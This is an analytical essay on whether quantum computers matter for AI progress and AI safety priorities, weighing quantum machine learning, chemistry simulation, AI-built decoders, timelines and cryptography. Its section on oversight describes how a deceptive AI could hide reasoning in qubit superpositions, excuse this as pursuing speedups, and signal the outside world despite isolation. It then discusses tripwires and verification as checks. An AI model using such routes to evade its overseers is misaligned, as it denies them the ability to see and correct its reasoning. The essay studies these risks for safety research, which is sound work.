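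Huang and colleagues tested this on Google's Sycamore processor with up to 40 qubits, enough for two copies of a 20-qubit state. A neural network on an ordinary computer then had to identify, from the measurements, which of two candidate patterns the state contained. The network had trained only on simulations with fewer than eight qubits. Despite the noise, it reached 70% accuracy with far fewer runs than any conventional method would need. However, Sycamore had prepared the states itself, so the test didn't involve a sensor or an unknown natural system.

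Noise in a quantum memory can remove the advantage. In *Noise threshold for learning with quantum memory*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) consider the fraction of the signal that survives storage along each of a qubit's three axes. If the squares of the three fractions add up to 1 or less, the exponential advantage disappears. When the noise is equal along all axes, each fraction has to be above about 58%. On a superconducting processor, a three-qubit error-correcting code was enough to turn a shrinking advantage into a growing one.

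None of this applies to text or images, because an ordinary computer can copy them freely and read them repeatedly without changing them. Loading a photograph into qubits would produce a quantum state, but the computer already has all the information in the photograph. The theorem is about how many times an experiment must be run, and a stored file needs no further runs.

This difference also explains why dequantization doesn't undo the result. Classical algorithms like Tang's need quick access to the entries of a table, and learning those entries accurately enough from an unknown quantum state would take exponentially many runs.

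Spiropulu and Neven imagine quantum sensors that search for dark matter or record particle collisions and pass their states directly to a quantum computer. They acknowledge that the hardware for this transfer still has to be developed. An AI system with such sensors might discover things that no other system could. But human scientists lack this ability, so AGI in the usual sense doesn't require it.

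### How much chemistry ordinary computers can do

Chemists already train AI models on calculated energies, and Spiropulu and Neven argue that quantum computers could make those energies more accurate. But classical methods have improved a great deal. The most widely used one, density functional theory, works with the density of a molecule's electrons instead of exponentially many amplitudes. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. One term in its formula is unknown, and chemists have spent over 60 years looking for good approximations to it.

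Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained a neural network called Skala to supply this term, using about 400,000 energy differences that slower classical methods had calculated. On a standard benchmark for main-group elements, such as carbon and oxygen, its weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole. That is lower than the error of approximations that require more computation, but still above the usual target of 1, known as chemical accuracy.

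The reply is that main-group chemistry is the easy case. In molecules with strongly correlated electrons, which often contain iron or similar metals, many arrangements of the electrons can matter at once. Standard methods for calculating training data start from a single arrangement, so they are less reliable for these molecules. *From Promise to Practice* (2026) predicts little quantum advantage for weakly correlated molecules and identifies strongly correlated ones as the real opportunity.

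The usual example is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) used ordinary computers to estimate its ground-state energy to within about 1.25 kilocalories per mole. The model they used, whose electron states would take 152 qubits to represent, has long been a target for quantum computing. The electrons have 78,750 plausible arrangements, but each low-energy state resembled a single one. Zhai and colleagues could therefore rank the arrangements with methods that need little computation and reserve the more demanding methods for the best candidates.

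Their estimate relies on extrapolations that no formal theory supports. They calculate that a stricter version would take about 23 hours on Frontier at full efficiency. A recent estimate for a quantum computer is 8.6 hours, provided the computer starts from a state reasonably similar to the right one. FeMoco is therefore no longer clearly beyond classical computers, although a quantum computer might still be faster.

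Quantum calculation might also cost more than ordinary computing. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an hour on a whole quantum computer costs $7,000, which it calls optimistic. Ordinary computers would then be cheaper for six of the seven difficult molecules studied, and whether they would be cheaper for FeMoco depends on the classical method used. At that hourly price, the quantum calculation for FeMoco would cost about $230,000.

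The same paper gives some support to the case for better training data. For one version of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, an earlier classical calculation had converged on the wrong state, and its published energy was about 20 kilocalories per mole too high. A model trained on such numbers would reproduce the error. Another classical method was enough to find it, though.

Quantum computers would also produce data slowly. Koh and colleagues estimate about half an hour for the fastest of their seven calculations and almost nine days for the slowest. Even at half an hour each, one quantum computer would need 22 years to produce 400,000 examples like Skala's. Quantum computers are more likely to supply a few very accurate results, which developers could use to correct a model trained mostly on classical data.

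Spiropulu and Neven's reply is stronger for dynamics, meaning how a system changes over time. Classical methods that find a ground state often fail for dynamics because entanglement tends to grow as the system evolves. Their example is fusion research, where physicists want to know how hot, dense fuel slows a fast alpha particle. The pressures are comparable to those in Jupiter's core, and experiments last at most a few billionths of a second. An AI model can't learn this behavior from data that nobody has been able to measure or compute.

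I think this is where quantum training data look most useful, though the market for them is uncertain.

*Hunting for quantum advantage in electronic structure calculations*, a 2026 paper on classical benchmarks for quantum chemistry, acknowledges that some quantum dynamics has become extremely hard to simulate classically. However, it reports difficulty identifying practical problems on which quantum computers will reliably outperform classical ones in the near future.

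### What AI does for quantum computers

Klusch and colleagues treat AI for quantum computing and quantum computing for AI as separate directions of research. AI for quantum computing has produced more practical results so far. One example is decoding, the part of error correction that works out which errors probably occurred from the pattern of failed checks. Google's AlphaQubit decodes errors with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Developers can train it on as many simulated errors as they like, then fine-tune it on data from a real processor.

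A common measure of error correction is the factor by which the logical error rate falls each time the code grows by one step. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives this factor as 2.18 ± 0.09 with AlphaQubit and 2.04 ± 0.02 with a leading conventional decoder. The difference is small and somewhat uncertain, but it compounds. If it held over ten steps, the final error rate with AlphaQubit would be roughly half that with the conventional decoder, about the same gain as growing the code by one more step.

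The original AlphaQubit needed about 24 microseconds per round of checks. A superconducting processor completes a round in about one microsecond, so the decoder would have fallen further behind with each round. Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) report in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* that AlphaQubit 2 takes less than a microsecond per round on commercial AI chips. It keeps up with surface codes of distance 11, which use about 240 physical qubits per logical qubit. Large computations will probably need bigger codes.

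AI also helps design quantum circuits. Zhang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, to optimize the circuits for their molecular simulations. Spiropulu and Neven add that AI can tune processors, inspect chips for defects and learn which designs perform best. AI models have also contributed to theoretical results about quantum algorithms, including the quartic gap in linear algebra and the memory advantage for randomly ordered data.

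### Which technology matures first?

Spiropulu and Neven expect a "virtuous cycle" in which each technology speeds up the other. At present, nearly all the practical help goes from AI to quantum computing. AI systems running on ordinary chips already prove major theorems and write software. Quantum computers have around 100 good qubits, while Koh and colleagues' calculations would need between 1.3 and 6.1 million physical qubits, or up to 18 million by a more detailed estimate.

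AGI therefore seems more likely to arrive before large quantum computers than after them, though progress in AI could stall. If AGI does come first, it might help build quantum computers, but engineers would still need time to manufacture and test the hardware. More capable AI would also find better classical algorithms, which could solve some of the problems that quantum computers are meant for.

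### Better materials for ordinary chips

Quantum computers might also speed up AI indirectly, by helping to improve the chips it runs on. Spiropulu and Neven mention "designer materials" and high-temperature superconductors, but don't extend the idea to AI chips. A quantum computer would first simulate candidate materials, perhaps for memory that uses less energy or wires that lose less energy as heat. Researchers would use the results to choose candidates, or to train a classical model that could screen many more. Laboratories would then make and test the best ones, and chipmakers would have to work them into their manufacturing before developers could train AI more cheaply.

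The first stage is plausible for some materials. Electrons in silicon are weakly correlated, and density functional theory already describes many of silicon's properties well. Quantum simulation could help more with magnetic materials, superconductors and certain metal oxides, whose electrons are often strongly correlated. But classical methods for simulating these materials are also improving, and a chipmaker can't determine from a material's energy whether it can be produced without defects or will survive the heat of manufacturing.

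The later stages are slow. Hafnium-based insulators, which reduced the current leaking through transistors, took roughly a decade to get from early research to mass production in 2007. A new material that took as long could affect when AGI arrives only if AGI were still more than a decade away when quantum computers became large enough to find that material.

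## The argument for leaving quantum computing out of AI research priorities

Large quantum computers may well arrive after AGI, and most proposals for running AI on them look impractical. People who work on AI risk still have to decide whether to study quantum computing in case it matters. In 2019, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Moreno advised against this for nearly everyone in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Sevilla was then a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Moreno was a doctoral student in quantum computing. They called their argument exploratory and warned that they might have missed something important.

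### A faster black box

The argument uses three rules of thumb about quantum computers:

- Speedup: a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than a classical one, and usually the gain is only quadratic.
- Obfuscation: nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it is running.
- Isolation: a quantum computer can't affect the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

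Sevilla and Moreno infer from the speedup rule that quantum computers supply computing power but no new concepts. They note that computer scientists usually first state a problem precisely, then find a solution that works in theory, then write an inefficient program, and finally write a practical one. In chess, this process lasted from Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer play to Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov.

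They think alignment research is still at the first stage. Inverse reinforcement learning gives a precise statement of one part of the problem, inferring people's goals from their behavior. But researchers haven't agreed on a precise statement of the whole problem, and quantum computing has only helped with problems that already had one. Factoring, for example, was well defined long before Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for it.

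Quantum computers might create what Sevilla and Moreno call a compute overhang, in which known but slow algorithms suddenly become practical. But they wouldn't settle which goals an AI system should have or how to describe them. Alignment researchers can treat a quantum computer as a very fast classical one, just as they already ignore whether a system will run on graphics chips or a single processor.

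Tang's classical algorithm for recommendations came from studying a quantum one, so quantum computing has contributed some ideas as well as speed. But the algorithm fits the pattern because it is a faster solution to a problem that was already well defined. Perrier and Bennett's quantum agents, which can't copy their own memories, are closer to a new concept, but they would matter to alignment researchers only if someone could build them.

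The black-box approach also assumes that an AI system's safety doesn't depend on how much computing power it has. Sevilla and Moreno argue that a design isn't safe if exponentially more computing power would make it dangerous. That is a reasonable standard for a complete solution, but practical safety work often relies on limits to what a system can do. A developer might release a model because tests show that it can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and much faster hardware could make those tests outdated. The developer would then have to repeat them, which requires knowing how much faster the hardware is but doesn't require understanding how a qubit works.

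### Computing power has mattered more than many experts expected

Calling quantum computers mere accelerators may make them sound less important than they would be. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe a survey of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI. They asked how funding of $100 billion a year would change the participants' forecasts. Most expected no great benefit, and many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. (AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that a typo sometimes turned the $100 billion into $1 billion.)

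Actual spending has far exceeded that scenario. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported investing more than $300 billion of capital in 2025. Not all of this was for AI, but much of it paid for data centers and chips. A large part of AI's progress since 2009 has come from training bigger networks on more data, so hardware that made training ten times cheaper would be a major event even without new ideas.

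Grabowska and Gunia are more skeptical about computing power. They argue that speeding up existing algorithms would bring only limited progress toward superintelligence, because today's systems are specialized and lack general reasoning. This description fits current AI models badly, since a single model can write software, discuss history and help prove a theorem. But many researchers share a milder version of their doubt. TechSpot reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely to lead to AGI.

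Sevilla and Moreno accept that quantum speedups could make AI more capable. They worry that developers might then rely on brute-force search instead of designs they understand, which would make AI more opaque. Something similar has already happened without quantum computers. Developers choose the general layout of a neural network, but training sets its weights, and nobody fully understands the result.

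### What an overseer couldn't see

Sevilla and Moreno distinguish incentive design (building an AI system so that it pursues good goals) from active oversight (watching the system and intervening if something looks wrong). Their black-box argument covers only incentive design, because the hardware can affect what an overseer can watch even though it doesn't affect which goals are good.

An overseer can pause a program on an ordinary computer, copy its memory and let it continue. But if an AI system did part of its reasoning in a superposition of 50 logical qubits, an overseer who measured them halfway through would get 50 bits and ruin the rest of the computation. In a normal run, the overseer could read only what went into the quantum part and what came out.

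The AI system would also have a plausible excuse, since it might be keeping information in a superposition just to use the quantum speedup. An ordinary system would look suspicious if it encrypted its notes for no obvious reason. Still, Sevilla and Moreno point out that a deceptive system might have easier ways to hide its plans, such as a classical code that its overseers can't break.

The overseer could still learn something about the computation. The list of gates is ordinary text, and anyone who has it can rerun the computation and stop it at a different point. Estimating the probability of one chosen event to within about 1% takes roughly 10,000 runs, however many qubits there are. This is enough to check a specific suspicion, but not to notice something nobody thought to look for.

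Sevilla and Moreno suggest a quantum tripwire, an extra qubit that changes to 1 in any part of the superposition where a forbidden condition occurs. That part of the computation then freezes. If the frozen parts have a total probability of one in a million, an overseer who simply measured the extra qubit would need about a million runs to detect the condition. Amplitude estimation, a relative of Grover's algorithm, could reduce this to the equivalent of a few thousand. But somebody would have to define the forbidden condition in advance, which is a large part of the difficulty with ordinary AI too.

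Overseers could also check whether a quantum computer had run the program they gave it. In 2018, Urmila Mahadev found a way to do this with an ordinary computer, assuming that quantum computers can't break a certain kind of encryption. Her method would detect a machine that ran a different program, but it wouldn't reveal whether the program they gave it served a harmful purpose.

The isolation rule doesn't make oversight easier. Under the rule, a quantum AI system loses some superposition when it acts on the world, but Sevilla and Moreno explain why an overseer can't simply watch for the loss. A qubit may have a definite value without any loss of superposition, because its value is the same in every part of the superposition, and measuring the qubit to find out can itself destroy the superposition. The rule wouldn't confine the system either, since it could still send a message by giving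 up some of its superposition.

The other exceptions involve an overseer who has a quantum computer when the AI system doesn't. The overseer could run checks that the system couldn't, and might also generate rewards from a pattern that only a quantum computer can calculate efficiently, which would make the rewards harder to manipulate. Sevilla and Moreno aren't sure that anyone could keep the system away from quantum computers for long enough. Several companies already rent them out over the internet.

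### Alignment research since 2019

Sevilla and Moreno thought these exceptions had little relevance because most alignment work was incentive design. They based this on the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agendas, and Iterated Distillation and Amplification, a plan for using AI systems to help train stronger ones safely.

Much of today's work is active oversight of AI. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside neural networks to find out how the networks reach their answers, and other researchers monitor the reasoning that models write down as they work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, is developing ways to measure how well automated monitors perform. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists this work as a main area, alongside risk assessment and capability testing.

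So the paper's reason for setting the exceptions aside no longer holds. If advanced AI systems reasoned in superpositions, a much larger share of alignment research would lose its tools than would have in 2019. But this makes no practical difference while AI runs on classical chips, because developers can record every weight and intermediate result. They struggle to understand what those numbers mean, and expertise in quantum measurement doesn't help with that.

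A classical AI system that sometimes called a quantum computer would be only slightly harder to oversee. Its developers could log every request and reply. If it asked for the factors of a number, they could check the answer by multiplying. They could also reset the qubits after each request so that the system couldn't store hidden notes there. Obfuscation would be a serious problem only if much of the system's reasoning took place in qubits.

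### Three conditions for making it a priority

Quantum expertise would deserve priority in AI safety only if three conditions all held:

1. Useful quantum computers arrive before AGI.
2. They speed up something that limits AI progress.
3. The speedup changes what safety researchers should do.

Nobody has a good basis for assigning probabilities to these three conditions, and multiplying separate guesses would understate how likely the first two are to hold together. If AI progress stalled for lack of computing power, quantum computers would have longer to arrive and would be more useful when they did.

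### The pace of classical AI

The evidence on timing favors AGI arriving before useful quantum computers. METR tracks AI progress by each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original results, the best models' time horizons doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

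Models do worse on work that requires judgment than on work with answers that are easy to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic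 in October 2026*, 2026).

After METR published this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They use the term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Naam (2026) disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

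If performance on real work trailed the benchmarks but improved equally fast, even the larger gap would amount to a delay of only about 21 months, because a factor of 41 is between five and six doublings of four months each. But Naam says the gap is widening, so the delay could be much longer.

A delay of 21 months would probably not be enough for quantum computers to catch up. Useful ones would arrive before AGI only if AI slowed down for a long time or the number of qubits grew roughly ten-thousandfold within a few years. AI might speed up the engineering by helping with error correction and circuit design, but then capable AI would already have arrived.

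### Would quantum computers remove a bottleneck?

Even if a quantum computer arrived early, it would have to speed up something that limits AI to matter. Estimates of the point at which quantum computers would outperform classical ones at training neural networks suggest this is unlikely, and the proven memory savings apply to linear classifiers rather than large language models.

Grabowska and Gunia discuss another candidate, reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. Several studies have found quadratic speedups for choosing an agent's next action. But Vedran Dunjko and colleagues pointed out that the agent also has to take the action and observe the result, and a quantum computer doesn't make the outside world respond faster. Suppose a coding agent spends one hour deciding what to write and nine hours waiting for tests to run. Making its decisions instantaneous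 would save only 10% of the time.

The same difficulty may be less severe in a simulated environment, because a quantum computer could in principle run the simulation too. But it would have to run the whole simulator on its slow gates, and many of the most useful environments for training AI are ordinary software.

Bayesian inference, which means updating probabilities as evidence comes in, is another proposed use. Exact inference in large networks of related events is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Grabowska and Gunia write that quantum computers certainly can't solve the hardest of these problems efficiently. Most specialists expect this to be true, but nobody has proved it. Practical AI systems mostly use approximations, so a quantum method would have to beat those.

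Computing power may not be the main limit on AI progress now. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. More computing power would presumably still help, since companies keep buying chips. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, though it notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. If the finding is right, AI doesn't need quantum computers to keep improving quickly.

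### Would it change what researchers do?

Even a large quantum speedup might change the research agenda little. If quantum computers made training ten times cheaper, safety researchers would have less time and would face stronger models. They would want to know how large the speedup was, when it would arrive and who would have it. But their work on monitoring, testing and interpreting those models would otherwise stay the same if the finished models still ran on ordinary chips.

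Sevilla and Moreno raise the subtler possibility that quantum hardware might favor particular AI designs. For example, it might greatly reduce the computation needed for large searches but not for training neural networks. Researchers who foresaw this could prepare for systems that search rather than for today's language models. But they would first need to predict which designs would benefit, and Sevilla and Moreno leave open whether anyone can. AI systems that reason in qubits would bring the most direct change, but they are also the furthest from anything that exists.

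### Reasons to keep some people on it

The risk of catastrophe alone doesn't favor work on quantum AI over work on the systems that companies are training now. A quantum AI system that nobody could inspect might cause a catastrophe, and even an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention. But ordinary AI could also cause one, and it already exists. Switching to quantum work would be justified only if an hour of it reduced total risk by more than an hour spent on ordinary AI.

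Studying how to monitor quantum computations might be worthwhile for the first few people who do it. Very few researchers work on this, while many already study how to monitor language models, so someone who started now could find simple results that others had missed. Much of this work can probably wait, because a machine with thousands of logical qubits would take years to build and would be hard to keep secret. Waiting would be riskier if AI made hardware development much faster, since there would be less warning.

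The case for a few specialists is stronger. Companies regularly announce quantum breakthroughs in AI, and most safety researchers can't tell whether an announcement reflects a new algorithm or a comparison with a weak classical rival. A specialist who can tell the difference may spare many others from having to learn the subject. In Sevilla and Moreno's paper, for example, a quantum computing student helped work out what alignment researchers could safely ignore. Specialists could also study quantum tripwires and track whether any of the three conditions is becoming more plausible.

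A separate concern is that few organizations can build advanced quantum computers, and some of them, including Google, also develop leading AI models. If one of these machines did give a large advantage in AI, its owner might gain a lead that competitors couldn't match by buying more chips. Sevilla and Moreno list this among their open questions, along with how easily governments could monitor laboratories with quantum computers.

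The black-box argument doesn't apply to the concern about concentrated ownership of quantum computers, because it is about how AI works, not who controls the hardware. Governments would be sensible to track who owns large quantum computers and what runs on them, but that is mainly a job for policy staff with technical advice, and concentrated ownership could make it easier. For now, control over ordinary AI chips matters far more.

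### What researchers have said

Many people in the field have dismissed the connection, but mostly in passing. In December 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that classical computers could solve the same problems far more efficiently and questioned whether anyone could build useful quantum computers. His colleague Mike Schroepfer called the technology "irrelevant to what we're doing" because it was so far off. Meta had stayed out of quantum computing while Google and Microsoft invested heavily, according to The Quantum Insider, which reported both men's remarks.

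LeCun's remark is too sweeping, since no known classical method factors large numbers as efficiently as Shor's algorithm would. At the same event, he said that AGI was decades away and that AI would be stuck at the level of a cat or dog for years. That prediction now looks wrong, so his forecasts alone are weak evidence.

Orzel (2025), a physicist, gives more of an argument in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*. He explains that quantum computers speed up only a narrow class of problems and that AI doesn't obviously belong to it. Both fields use a lot of linear algebra, but AI's may not be the kind that quantum computers speed up. He advises readers to stop listening to anyone who calls quantum computing the key to AI. This advice works well against sales talk, but following it would also mean ignoring some serious proposals, such as training AI on simulations of quantum dynamics.

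Skeptics in online discussions often suspect that people connect quantum computing with artificial general intelligence because both seem mysterious. That may explain some of the idea's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the idea is wrong.

A few prominent people have argued that quantum computing matters for AGI. Peter Chapman, then chief executive of IonQ, argued that AGI would probably need quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* (2020). IonQ sells quantum computers, so he had an obvious interest in the claim. The philosopher David Pearce has predicted that classical computers will never efficiently handle complex real-world tasks that require binding, by which he means combining separate features into a unified whole. AI models on ordinary chips now describe complicated scenes well, so his prediction could hold only for some narrower kind of task.

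Surveys provide almost no evidence of what AI researchers think about quantum computing. The 2009 survey by Goertzel and colleagues asked whether AGI would require quantum computing or hypercomputation, but neither their article nor AI Impacts' summary gives the answers. In a 2011 survey on machine intelligence by the Future of Humanity Institute, one participant listed large-scale quantum computing among the milestones on the way to human-level AI. No large recent survey appears to have asked AI researchers about it. The impression that most of them disregard quantum computing comes from what they work on and from scattered remarks like LeCun's.

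### Cryptography is different

AI companies still have reason to consider quantum computers when they protect their data. Orzel calls factoring the "killer app" of quantum computing, and much of the internet's security has relied on factoring and similar problems being too hard to solve. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could recover the secret keys that this security depends on. An attacker could then read private messages and forge the digital signatures that show whether a software update is genuine.

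An intruder can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. Model weights stolen from an AI company today might be nearly worthless by then, but its users' private conversations could stay sensitive for decades.

Grover's algorithm is much less of a threat. Many systems encrypt the data itself with a 128-bit key, and finding that key would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ quantum queries. At 10 milliseconds per query, the search would take a single quantum computer more than four billion years. A 256-bit key would take even longer to find.

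The main remedy is to replace the vulnerable methods with ones believed to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for such methods in 2024. These methods run on ordinary computers, so an AI company's security engineers can adopt them now without knowing how to build a quantum computer.
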